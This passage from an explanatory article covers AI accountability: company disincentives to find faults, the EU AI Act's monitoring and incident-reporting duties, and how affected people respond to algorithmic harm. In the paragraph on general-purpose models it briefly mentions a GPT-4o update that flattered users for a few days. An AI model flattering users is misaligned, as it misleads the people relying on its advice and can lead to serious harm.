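Companies also have reasons not to look closely for faults. Rao and colleagues list the cost of monitoring, trade secrets, competitive pressure and the legal risk of disclosing information. The state lawsuits give developers a reason to find faults before a court does, but they could also discourage developers from looking, because a careful record of known faults could become evidence against the company that kept it.

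Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse information about its performance for as long as it is in use. Deployers must monitor the system and tell the provider about serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider must normally report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

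Most of these duties have no practical effect yet, because the July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even then, a provider that studied only repayment records would miss the deckhand whom the bank had refused.

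The Act does not class a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk merely because people ask it for advice. But Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The GPT-4o update came before both dates. A company might still not have to report a similar update today, because a few days of flattery would have to lead to serious harm and the company would have to learn of it.

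### When nobody acts

People affected by a system sometimes respond to harm without waiting for its developer or a regulator to act. DeVrio and colleagues collected 96 cases of harm from algorithms and identified 169 ways that people without control over the systems had responded. They grouped the responses by whether people were protecting themselves, pressuring those in charge or building their own strength.

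The quickest protection from a system's faults often comes from its users. Bangladeshi Facebook users who felt that the site's moderators misunderstood them added English translations to their posts. Food delivery workers in China ignored the routes their apps suggested and took faster ones. To protect children and families, social workers adjusted risk scores they believed were wrong.

These workarounds can also hide a fault from the developer. Some Amazon delivery drivers knew that an AI camera was getting them wrongly punished for unsafe driving, so they braked once before a stop sign for the camera and again where they could see the junction. The records would then show few violations at stop signs, and someone who checked only those records might conclude that the camera was working well.

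Pressure is more likely to change the system itself. When an algorithm set students' A-level grades, students and teachers protested around the world, and the authorities replaced its results with grades from teachers. Other people have used lawsuits, complaints to government agencies or press conferences. They often share information first, as San Diego residents did when they studied the documents behind a plan for "smart" streetlights and then lobbied the city council.

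DeVrio and colleagues did not measure how often each response worked, and even a success may not last. Twitter's users persuaded the company to change its photo crop, but Elon Musk disbanded its AI ethics team after buying the company. The students could easily discover that many others had the same complaint about the same algorithm, whereas people who get harmful advice from a chatbot usually get it in a private conversation and may not know that there are others they could join.
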